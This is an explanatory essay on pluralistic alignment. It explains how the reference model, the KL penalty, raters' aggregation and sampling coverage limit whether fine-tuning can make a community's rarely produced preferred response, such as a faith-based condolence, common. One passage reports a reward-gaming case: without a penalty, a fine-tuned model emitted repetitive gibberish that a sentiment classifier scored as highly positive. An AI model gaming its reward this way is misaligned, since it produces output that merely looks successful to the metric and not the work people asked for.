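# How pretraining corpus composition limits whose preferred responses fine-tuning can reach

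## How a language model is trained and what fine-tuning starts from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing, the pretraining corpus. During post-training, developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples and human judgments so that it gives responses people prefer. Most post-training methods keep the model fairly close to the pretrained one, whose tendencies come from the corpus. Fine-tuning may therefore fail to produce the responses preferred by a community that wrote little of the corpus. How often this happens and where the limit lies are open questions in pluralistic alignment, the study of how AI systems can serve people whose values differ.

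### Pretraining and the base model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Even small models train on a great deal of text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from a training run of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. That run had covered about four trillion tokens by the end of its first stage. Many developers then add midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller and more selected body of text.

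Nothing in this procedure specifically rewards helpful answers. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

The model as it stands after pretraining is the base model, and for present purposes the useful way to think of it is as a probability distribution over responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the distribution as a product. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of a response y, then

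P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Any particular reply of a hundred words has a minute probability, so it is more useful to add up the probabilities of all the replies that share some property, which together form a response type. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One type of reply draws on religious faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), and another is secular ("Remember that healing takes time"). One can estimate the probability of each type by sampling a thousand replies from the model and counting. If 20 of them draw on faith, that type has a probability of about 2 percent for that prompt. The count depends on how the prompt is formatted, since a base model may well continue the user's sentence as a diary entry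 or a forum post unless the format makes clear that a reply comes next.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count toward the training objective. For InstructGPT, which started from the base model GPT-3, about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Recent datasets are far larger and rely less on people. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open post-training recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses that other language models wrote. A model that imitates such responses can pick up those models' leanings as well as their skills.

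Preference optimization follows SFT and makes the model more likely to produce responses that people judge better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers compare several responses to one prompt, normally generated by the model itself, and choose the best or rank them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine at a time. Developers use the labelers' judgments to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The difference between two responses' numbers determines the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the first, with a difference of 1 corresponding to about 73 percent.

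The reward model predicts the preferences of the people it learned from imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that these were the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly the labelers and the researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

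The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Many newer recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, developers often use that program instead of the reward model.

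Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither the separate reward model nor the sampling. It takes a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those of a frozen earlier model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains why this works. Once RLHF has reached its best solution, one can calculate the reward of a response from how much more or less probable the response has become, up to a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

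### The penalty for moving away

The frozen earlier model is the reference model. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), it is a copy of either the SFT model or the base model. To keep the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, developers usually measure the distance between them with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under that model than under the reference model.

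Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with a faith-based reply 10 percent of the time and a secular one 90 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50 percent of the time. The faith-based reply becomes five times as probable, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. The secular reply falls to 5/9 of its old probability, and the natural logarithm of 5/9 is −0.59. Because the fine-tuned model gives each reply half the time, the divergence is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × (−0.59), or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

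RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer sets β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution, which applies whenever training raises the probability of a response that was unlikely under the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. For a given reward and β, the best trade-off has an exact formula that includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor.

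Ziegler and colleagues, who took the idea of the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, used it despite this drawback for two main reasons. It kept the text coherent and on topic, which their labelers were not judging, and it kept the model producing text that the reward model could score reliably. In one experiment, the task was to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful tone, and the reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model continued quite different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such output 99.97 percent positive. Adding a bonus for varied output only produced more varied gibberish. A reward model is reliable on text like its training data, and an optimizer with no other constraint will find text that it scores wrongly.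 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the reason for the penalty.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty in InstructGPT but changed the reference model to the SFT model. They applied the penalty at every token, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimization of the reward model. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translation from French, so they also mixed in further updates on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The final InstructGPT models were therefore constrained by both the SFT model and the pretraining corpus.

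### What recent recipes do

Since then many developers have weakened the penalty, and some have removed it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common β for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and uses β = 1 only as a stress test. The OLMo 2 training in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used 0.01, with a reward equal to ten times the checker's score, which makes the penalty weaker still. (A value of β means little until one knows the scale of the reward.)

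*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next models in that family, drops the term from reinforcement learning on the grounds that this leaves updates less restricted and caused neither over-optimization nor instability. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another recent language model, also drops it and says that large open reinforcement learning systems have converged on leaving it out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the term because a second model would not fit in the memory of the project's two graphics processors.

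Practice has not fully converged. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes one of the larger open models, keeps the penalty in its objective but varies its strength by domain. A weak penalty or none works better in areas such as mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty in long training runs because it stabilizes learning and preserves variety in the output. It also resets the reference model during training so that the penalty does not stop progress.

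A recipe with no KL term in reinforcement learning may still have used a reference model at an earlier stage. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect training data, trains Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO with a β of 5, and then GRPO. That β is on a different scale from the 0.04. The OLMo 2 training also set β to 5, in a version of DPO that divides by the length of the response, so the coefficient on a whole 500-token reply is 0.01.

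This loosening probably matters less than it seems for a reply to someone in grief. Much of the case for dropping the penalty comes from tasks where a program checks the answer, so there is no learned reward to exploit. No program can check a condolence, so the reward has to come from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge. The original worry about exploiting the reward applies most strongly in these cases. Chang and colleagues therefore put the stage with a learned preference reward last in their pipeline, so that training spends as little time as possible optimizing a score that is easy to game.

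Removing the penalty would not automatically favor a small community either. Raheja and Pochhi describe a result on what they call preference collapse, in which the policy that maximizes expected reward without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. If the reward model reflects a secular majority, the faith-based reply goes from rare to absent. With or without a penalty, training begins from the SFT model's weights, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the model samples.

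### Communities and their preferred responses

A community here means any set of people who share something that affects which reply they would choose, such as a religion, country, language or political outlook. Its preferred response to a prompt is the response type its members would choose most often if they saw the alternatives side by side. The definition includes this condition because people who have only ever seen secular replies have had no chance to choose another kind.

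Preferences vary within every community. Many religious people would find a blessing from a chatbot out of place, and a mourner with no religion might welcome one. In *Position*, which set out a program for pluralistic alignment, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) recommend treating a group as having a distribution over answers rather than one average answer, and warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues found such differences in their survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, people's choices centered on balanced replies, but substantial numbers leaned toward traditional values and substantial numbers toward secular ones. Generalizations about what "Indians prefer" or "Americans prefer" will therefore be wrong about a great many people. Both replies to the grieving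 user are also reasonable in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, because large parts of the population would agree with each, so neither preference is simply a mistake that training should correct.

Suppose a base model answers "I'm struggling with a loss" with a faith-based reply about 2 times in 100, and most members of some community would choose such a reply. Can fine-tuning make such replies common, meaning that the model gives them by default when the prompt says nothing about religion? A user who mentions being Catholic and asks for a prayer poses a different and probably easier problem. A procedure that works only by wrecking the model's fluency, or by sampling an impractical number of replies, does not help the community much. A response type is therefore reachable for a given procedure if the procedure can make it common while keeping divergence, samples and data within acceptable limits.

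## What it costs to make a rare response common

Making a response type common requires divergence from the reference model and enough samples, and the amount of each depends mostly on how probable the type was under that model. As the type's probability falls, the required divergence grows slowly, while the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that probability, so sampling is usually the tighter limit for very rare types.

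### The best trade-off between reward and divergence

Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, let π(y | x) be the same probability after fine-tuning, and let r(x, y) be the reward. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses sampled from π. Suppose for now that training could produce any distribution at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the best one in a few lines. The KL divergence is itself an average, of ln(π/π_ref), so both terms fit under one average. After dividing by −β, the task is to minimize the average of

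ln [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

This would be a KL divergence if the bottom of the fraction added up to 1 over all responses. It adds up to some other number, Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) turns the bottom into a proper distribution and shifts the whole expression by a constant that does not depend on π. What is left is the divergence of π from that distribution, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical. So the optimum is

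π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts. A response that is very improbable under the prior needs a lot of evidence to become common.

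Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. The formula describes only the target, and a training run can fall well short of it. They note that in real runs reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, a regularity their account does not yet explain.

### From a single response to a response type

Now take a response type with total reference probability p, and suppose that every response in it earns Δ more reward than every response outside it. Adding up the formula over the two sets gives

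new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β),

where the odds are p/(1 − p). Reaching 50 percent means odds of 1, so exp(Δ/β) has to equal (1 − p)/p.

The divergence at that point is −½ × ln(4p(1 − p)) nats, the minimum needed to bring the type to 50 percent. A uniform bonus achieves this minimum because it preserves the relative probabilities within each set. Changing them, for example among the faith-based replies, would add divergence without making the type more common.

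| Probability under the reference model | Δ/β needed to reach 50% | Least KL divergence (nats) | Chance that four samples include the type | Average draws to see it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 59% | 5 |
| 0.04 | 3.18 | 0.94 | 15% | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 3.91 | 0.04% | 10,000 |

The condolence that draws on faith, which appears 2 percent of the time, falls between the first two rows and the last. Making it common requires a Δ/β of 3.89 and at least 1.27 nats. A set of four samples includes it about 8 percent of the time.

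From the top row to the bottom, the response type becomes 2,000 times rarer and the number of draws grows 2,000-fold. The required reward advantage grows less than sevenfold and the divergence about seventeenfold, because both depend on the logarithm of p.

How strongly raters must prefer a response to produce a Δ/β of 9.21 depends on β. In the preference model behind RLHF, the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first. Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, at which the optimum raises a type of response from 1 in 10,000 to 50 percent if about 72 percent of raters prefer it in a direct comparison. At the β of 0.5 that they used for summarization, about 99 percent would have to prefer it, and at a β of 1 practically everyone would. A weak penalty is therefore unlikely to be what keeps a rare but well-liked response rare.

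The reference model still matters when people are divided. Using the same formula for two responses, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model's skew persists even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. If people split evenly between the faith-based and the secular condolence, Δ is zero and the probability of the faith-based one stays at 2 percent. If 70 percent prefer the faith-based one and β is 1, its probability rises only to about 4.5 percent.

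They consider this a bias because they want the model's output to match the share of people who hold each preference, and they propose a different regularizer to achieve that. A developer who wants the most popular reply every time would also object to this result, but for a different reason.

### DPO aims at the same target

DPO starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives β × ln(π*/π_ref) plus the constant that cancels in comparisons, so the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

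σ( β ln[π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a reward gap into a probability. DPO puts the model it is training in place of π* and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With enough comparisons of enough different responses, the best fit is π* itself, and the figures in the table carry over unchanged.

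"Enough different responses" is a hard condition to meet. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Raheja and Pochhi add that the reward implicit in DPO is poorly calibrated wherever that probability is small. They also describe a result by Song and colleagues that a method learning from a fixed dataset needs data covering the responses of every policy it might end up with, while one that keeps sampling as it learns needs coverage only of the best policy's responses.

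Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and made six comparison pairs from each set of four. In a dataset of that shape, a type of response with a probability of 0.04 would appear for about 3,800 of the openings, and one with a probability of 0.0001 would appear for about ten.

### Coverage and the number of draws

Coverage measures how readily a model produces the responses someone wants. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) defines it as the expected number of draws needed to get a good response, averaged over prompts, so a smaller number is better. For a single prompt, the expected number is 1/p, where p is the probability of a good response. The average of 1/p can be very large even when the average of p is not small. If good responses have a probability of 20 percent on half the prompts and 0.01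 percent on the other half, they make up about 10 percent of replies overall, but getting one takes about 5,000 draws on average.

The simplest use of coverage is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The model writes N responses, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. If the reward favors the community's type, the method fails only when none of the N responses is of that type, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. A 95 percent chance of success takes about 3/p draws, or 14, 74 and 30,000 for the three rows of the table. Huang and colleagues show that when p varies widely across prompts, a failure rate of ε takes about C/ε draws, where C is the coverage.

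Best-of-N also shows that a search can use a lot of compute yet diverge little from the reference model. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for four draws and 8.2 for 10,000.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure, the coverage profile. It is the share of responses sampled from a target distribution that are at most 1/N as likely under the model as under the target. Suppose the target is an even split between faith-based and secular condolences, and the model gives faith-based ones 2 percent of the time, with the same mix of wordings as the target. Every faith-based reply is then 1/25 as likely under the model as under the target, so the coverage profile is one half for N up to 25 and zero above that. Chen and colleagues prove that best-of-N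 with about N draws falls short of the target's reward by roughly this amount, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

The coverage principle holds that pretraining a model to predict the next token tends to give it good coverage of its corpus, and sooner than one would expect from the usual measure of prediction error. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's divergence from the data kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than divergence did.

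These results offer little assurance to a community whose responses are rare in the corpus. Chen and colleagues assume that the corpus already contains good responses to the task reasonably often, and say there is little hope otherwise. In their example, good responses make up 10 percent of the data, so a coverage error of ε on the corpus becomes an error of up to 10ε on the task. For a response that makes up 1 in 10,000, the same argument gives a bound of 10,000ε, which guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.0001.

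Their simplest illustration has the same catch. A model learns the frequency of a rare outcome from n examples. If n is several times 1/p, it will almost certainly learn a probability at least half the true one. If n is smaller, it may never see the outcome and put its probability at zero. With 10,000 examples of an outcome that occurs once in 10,000, the chance of seeing none is 37 percent. The theorem treats this as a small failure, because the missing outcome is such a small part of the data. For people who prefer that outcome, it is the whole of what they wanted. (A real language model also learns from related passages, so it would not put the probability at exactly zero.)

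Better training algorithms cannot entirely remove the need to draw samples. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of the largest ratio π*/π_ref samples, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the highest possible reward. Raising the probability of a type of response from 0.0001 to 0.5 makes the ratio 5,000.

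By contrast, the number of reward judgments need not grow with rarity if the algorithm selects informative responses. The proofs cover a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final layer of weights. Still, the difference matters in practice because members' time is much scarcer than computing power. A developer could sample 10,000 replies, use a classifier to find the few faith-based ones, and ask people to rate only those.

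### Three meanings of "unreachable"

Fine-tuning can fail to reach a response because the reference model gives it zero probability, because making it common would require too much divergence from that model, or because training samples it too rarely to learn from it. People who say a response "isn't in the model" may mean any of these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax function, whose outputs are always above zero, so every possible reply has some probability. The claim that a base model cannot produce a given reply is therefore almost always false if taken literally. True zeros can come from rounding or from sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens. If a reply did have a probability of zero, no reward could raise it, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

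The 3.91 nats in the bottom row of the table are a minimum, because a real training run will also make unintended changes that add to the divergence. How much divergence is acceptable depends on how far the developer trusts the reward. Ziegler and colleagues got cheerful gibberish because their reward was reliable only on ordinary text, and a developer with a similar reward model has good reason to keep β high.

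The rarity of samples has the most direct experimental evidence. Huang and colleagues note that if rewards are either 1 or 0 and no sampled reply earns a 1, the estimated gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is zero. They also show that coverage can collapse partway through training and that resetting the reference model counteracts this.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded four models for producing one exact film quotation, with no partial credit. To test the effect of starting probability, they repeated the experiment after supervised fine-tuning had made the quotation more probable.

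| Model | Unmodified model: before → after reinforcement learning | With prior fine-tuning on the quotation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

The unmodified models differ in size and training as well as in their starting points, so the middle column alone would prove little. Comparing across each row is more convincing, because the same model succeeds once the quotation is common enough. The 0.00 percent for Qwen3-8B comes from 10,000 samples, so the true probability is probably below 0.03 percent but may not be zero.

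The results do not point to a general threshold. Qwen2-7B started slightly below 3.9 percent on the quotation and reached 99.9 percent, but a different model that started at 3.9 percent on a competition mathematics problem reached only 10.2 percent.

Partial credit changed the outcome. When Clay and colleagues rewarded text for resembling the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B rose from the same 0.48 percent to nearly 50 percent. When they rewarded intermediate steps on the mathematics problem, the success rate rose from 3.9 to 92.2 percent. They conclude that the barrier is all-or-nothing rewards, not reinforcement learning itself.

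This is somewhat encouraging for condolences, because a learned reward model gives every reply a graded score. A reply that mentions hope or the support of a congregation might score slightly higher than similar replies, and reinforcing it could make more openly religious replies likely enough to be sampled. This depends on the reward model scoring such replies correctly, which it may not do if the comparisons it was trained on rarely included them.

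### Rarity belongs to a type and a prompt

All these calculations use the probability of a response type, and they give absurd results when applied to one particular reply. Suppose each token of a 100-token reply has a probability of one half. The reply then has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and making that exact wording appear half the time would require at least 34 nats. The same would be true of the most ordinary secular condolence. A type is common because a very large number of possible replies belong to it. Chen and colleagues treat mathematics similarly, since many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer and only the answer has to be well covered.

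Confusing the probability of a single response with the probability of a type of response can make a skew look worse than it is. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They present this as evidence that imbalances extreme enough for fine-tuning to disregard the less probable response occur in practice. They acknowledge that much of the imbalance may come from length, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A faith-based reply of 40 tokens will normally be far more probable than one of 80, so a gap between them isn't evidence of how the model treats religion.

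The probability p of a response depends as much on the prompt as on the type of response. A model might answer "I'm struggling with a loss" with a faith-based reply 2 percent of the time, and do so far more often if the message continues "and my prayer group has been a comfort." The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and only the prompt differs. A measured p therefore describes only the prompts used to measure it, and a model with a low p for the shorter prompt may still have a great deal of relevant knowledge.

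Changing the prompt can also reduce the number of samples needed to obtain faith-based replies. A developer can generate them with the longer prompt and then use them as training examples for the shorter one. The model still has to diverge from its reference by the same amount on the shorter prompt.

### When the raters exclude a minority

So far Δ has been positive, meaning that the reward favors the community's response. It may not, even when the response is common in the corpus. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the secular condolence and 40 percent the faith-based one, and each gives their own choice 1 point more than the other. The average advantage of the faith-based reply is

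0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the faith-based reply by exp(−2), or 0.135. If the reference model gave the two types of reply equally often, the faith-based share falls from 50 percent to 12 percent. With a β of 0.04, it falls to 0.7 percent. If only the minority had supplied the ratings, the same model would give the faith-based reply almost every time.

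Real reward models fit one score per response to a pool of choices instead of averaging points. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives. With two options, that is a majority vote. If all the raters in the example always pick their own favorite, the faith-based reply falls to 1.7 percent at a β of 0.1.

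*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that with more than two options, the rule tends to favor compromises and rank polarizing responses low. Suppose 45 percent of people put a secular reply first, 40 percent a faith-based one and 15 percent a balanced one. The first two groups rank the balanced reply second, and the third is evenly split over the other two. The balanced reply then wins 57.5 percent of its comparisons on average, the secular one about 49 percent and the faith-based one about 44 percent. The faith-based reply comes last even though more than twice as many people put it first as the balanced reply, which wins. That may be sensible for a single default reply, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of "minority erasure" when averaging removes rare but important preferences.

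Without a KL penalty, a very small difference in group size can decide which response a model gives. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) constructs a case with many groups of nearly equal size, each caring only about its own favorite response, in which RLHF always produces the favorite of the slightly larger group. The KL penalty reduces this effect. If the responses start out equally likely, the one preferred by a 51 percent majority is given 60 percent of the time when β is 0.1, but 98 percent of the time when β is 0.01. Reward models may also exaggerate the gap. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted differences about as large where annotators disagreed as where they agreed, even after training on every annotator's labels.

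Fixing a skewed corpus does not fix unrepresentative raters, or vice versa. More religious text in the corpus might raise the faith-based reply from 2 percent to 50 percent in the base model, but preference optimization on the pooled choices above would then cut it to 1.7 percent. The two problems can also make each other worse. A response's Borda score depends on the alternatives it is compared with, and the model usually generates those. If it generates many near-identical secular replies, their number alone can change which response wins.

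## Three views of where the limit lies

The calculations so far take the probability of a response type under the reference model as given. Researchers disagree about why that probability is low for some communities' responses, and so about what would raise it. In the corpus view, the text a model was pretrained on sets the limit. In the hidden-response view, the model can already produce the missing responses, but post-training and the sampling of candidates keep them from appearing in its outputs. In the procedure view, the limit comes from the reference model, the penalty and the fine-tuning data, all of which developers can change, though doing so has drawbacks.

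### What counts as reaching a community

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Sorensen and colleagues, in *Position*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- A steerably pluralistic model responds faithfully when someone specifies a perspective, for example when a user mentions being Catholic and asks for a prayer.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.
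- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, possibly within one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. One model might write a good prayer on request but still answer "I'm struggling with a loss" with a secular reply almost every time. Another might mention both prayer and the passage of time in every condolence, which covers the range of views but may suit neither a religious mourner nor a secular one.

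Making a community's preferred response common by default is closest to distributional pluralism, with the community itself as the population. The choice of population matters. If a tenth of a country prefers faith-based condolences, a model that matches the country offers such condolences a tenth of the time, and a religious user usually gets something else. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, therefore ask anyone claiming success to state whose preferences define it. They also point out that a model can match a country's totals exactly while misrepresenting the preferences of every group within it, because the errors cancel.

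### The corpus view

In *The Culture Funnel: You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) attribute cultural failures to training data in which information about a culture is sparse or concentrated on a few places, so the model has little chance to learn how people elsewhere behave and what they value. They reject the assumption, common in work on cultural alignment, that a model already has the relevant knowledge and only needs the right prompt to show it. Some regions are at a double disadvantage because the little text about them is often in a language that is also rare in the corpus.

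The argument assumes that pretraining makes the model's probabilities follow the frequencies in the corpus, and that fine-tuning mostly reweights what pretraining supplied. Chen and colleagues' coverage principle formalizes the first premise. On the second, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) concludes that current alignment methods capture the useful, assistant-like part of a base model's behavior without extending it. The paper takes this as support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the conjecture that models learn their capabilities mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplifies a subset of them.

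These premises do not fully support the conclusion. With a weak penalty, reweighting alone can make a rare but well-liked response common. The view is stronger for knowledge. Suppose the corpus hardly describes a community's mourning customs. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer grief with a blessing, but the model might still name the wrong prayer or the wrong day for the memorial meal. Preference data would correct such mistakes slowly, because a labeler's choice among four replies conveys at most two bits of information, and all four may be wrong. Examples written by members of the community would teach the model far more, but that improvement would come from new text, as expected under the corpus view.

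*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning changes a model only along a few dominant directions established in pretraining, so the model loses sensitivity to minority groups even as its average alignment improves. This might be right, but restricting the number of directions does not restrict how far the model can move along each one. Fine-tuning data dominated by the majority could also produce the same loss of sensitivity without this restriction.

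Others reach the corpus view by studying the behavior of finished models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies cognitive biases such as the framing effect, in which irrelevant wording changes a choice. It distinguishes the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the observed bias, which fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) finds that models' political stances resemble those in their training data, and that most base models already show these stances.

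If the corpus view is correct, models built on the same base model should remain similar even when they are fine-tuned differently. Communities that rarely appear in the corpus should get worse answers even when users describe exactly what they want, and adding relevant text to the corpus should help them more than changing the reward.

Proponents of this view acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model. They also find that post-training data is more politically lopsided than the pretraining corpora, so a finished model's stance could come from either. Sahu and colleagues do not know how much culturally grounded text a model needs, or how much later training overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. Without a rough figure for the amount needed, no one can use this view to identify which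 communities have too little text.

### The hidden-response view

Zhang and colleagues argue that models have knowledge of varied values, and that the problem lies in their default responses, which favor certain values, and in how developers collect preferences. When a developer samples four replies independently, all four come from the same secular-leaning distribution. The labelers then choose among secular replies, and the reward model learns which one they like best. Zhang and colleagues compare the labeler to a person who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, but is offered only an apple or a banana.

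Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely in the same set. In practice, they ask the model to write several replies at once that represent diverse values. The request does not mention religion, so if a faith-based reply appears, the model included it without being told to. That is better evidence that the response was already in the model than a prayer written on request would be.

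*Position*, by Sorensen and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect post-training to hide responses. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the proportions in which internet users give different answers to a question. Preference optimization does not, so it may narrow an originally broad distribution. The argument applies only to the people who wrote the corpus. A base model could match their answers perfectly and still do very poorly at representing a community that hardly writes online.

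Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, add that post-training may make hidden responses harder to recover. They distinguish eliciting what a model knows from steering it, which means getting it to override its prior expectations in response to new information in the prompt. Current post-training helps with elicitation but harms steering, perhaps because it gives the model strong expectations that examples in the prompt cannot easily shift. A model might therefore state a community's beliefs accurately but fail to adopt a member's perspective from a few examples of that person's writing.

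Lake and colleagues accept that post-training makes replies more alike but dispute that much of value disappears. In their account, a fine-tuned model's single reply often covers the useful points that the base model spreads over several, and what drops out is mostly irrelevant or unhelpful. They describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. Their argument works well for a contested question, where a reader benefits from seeing both sides, but is less convincing for a condolence, since a mourner who wanted a blessing may not want a survey of ways to find comfort.

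Most of the evidence for this view comes from prompting, and it relies on Lake and colleagues' principle that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. The principle is sound only if the prompt does not supply the answer. Some of Lake and colleagues' prompts hint at the words in the target response, so those results are weaker evidence of what the base model would produce unaided. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can respond to the name of a group with a stereotype. For example, a reply that mentions God in every sentence belongs to the faith-based type, but religious mourners may dislike it.

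If the hidden-response view is right, base models will produce a wider range of responses than their fine-tuned versions, and general requests for variety will bring back missing responses. Ordinary fine-tuning methods will also work once the candidates include those responses, with no change to the corpus.

Zhang and colleagues test only two broad dimensions of values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression, and say that these do not cover all human variation. A model that can sound traditional may still misstate what a particular community's tradition requires. In *Position*, Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the target population as a promising way to represent it better.

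### The procedure view

Almost no response has a probability of exactly zero, so people who hold the procedure view ask how many samples, how much divergence and how much data each available change requires to reach a response. A change may also require computing power or make other responses worse.

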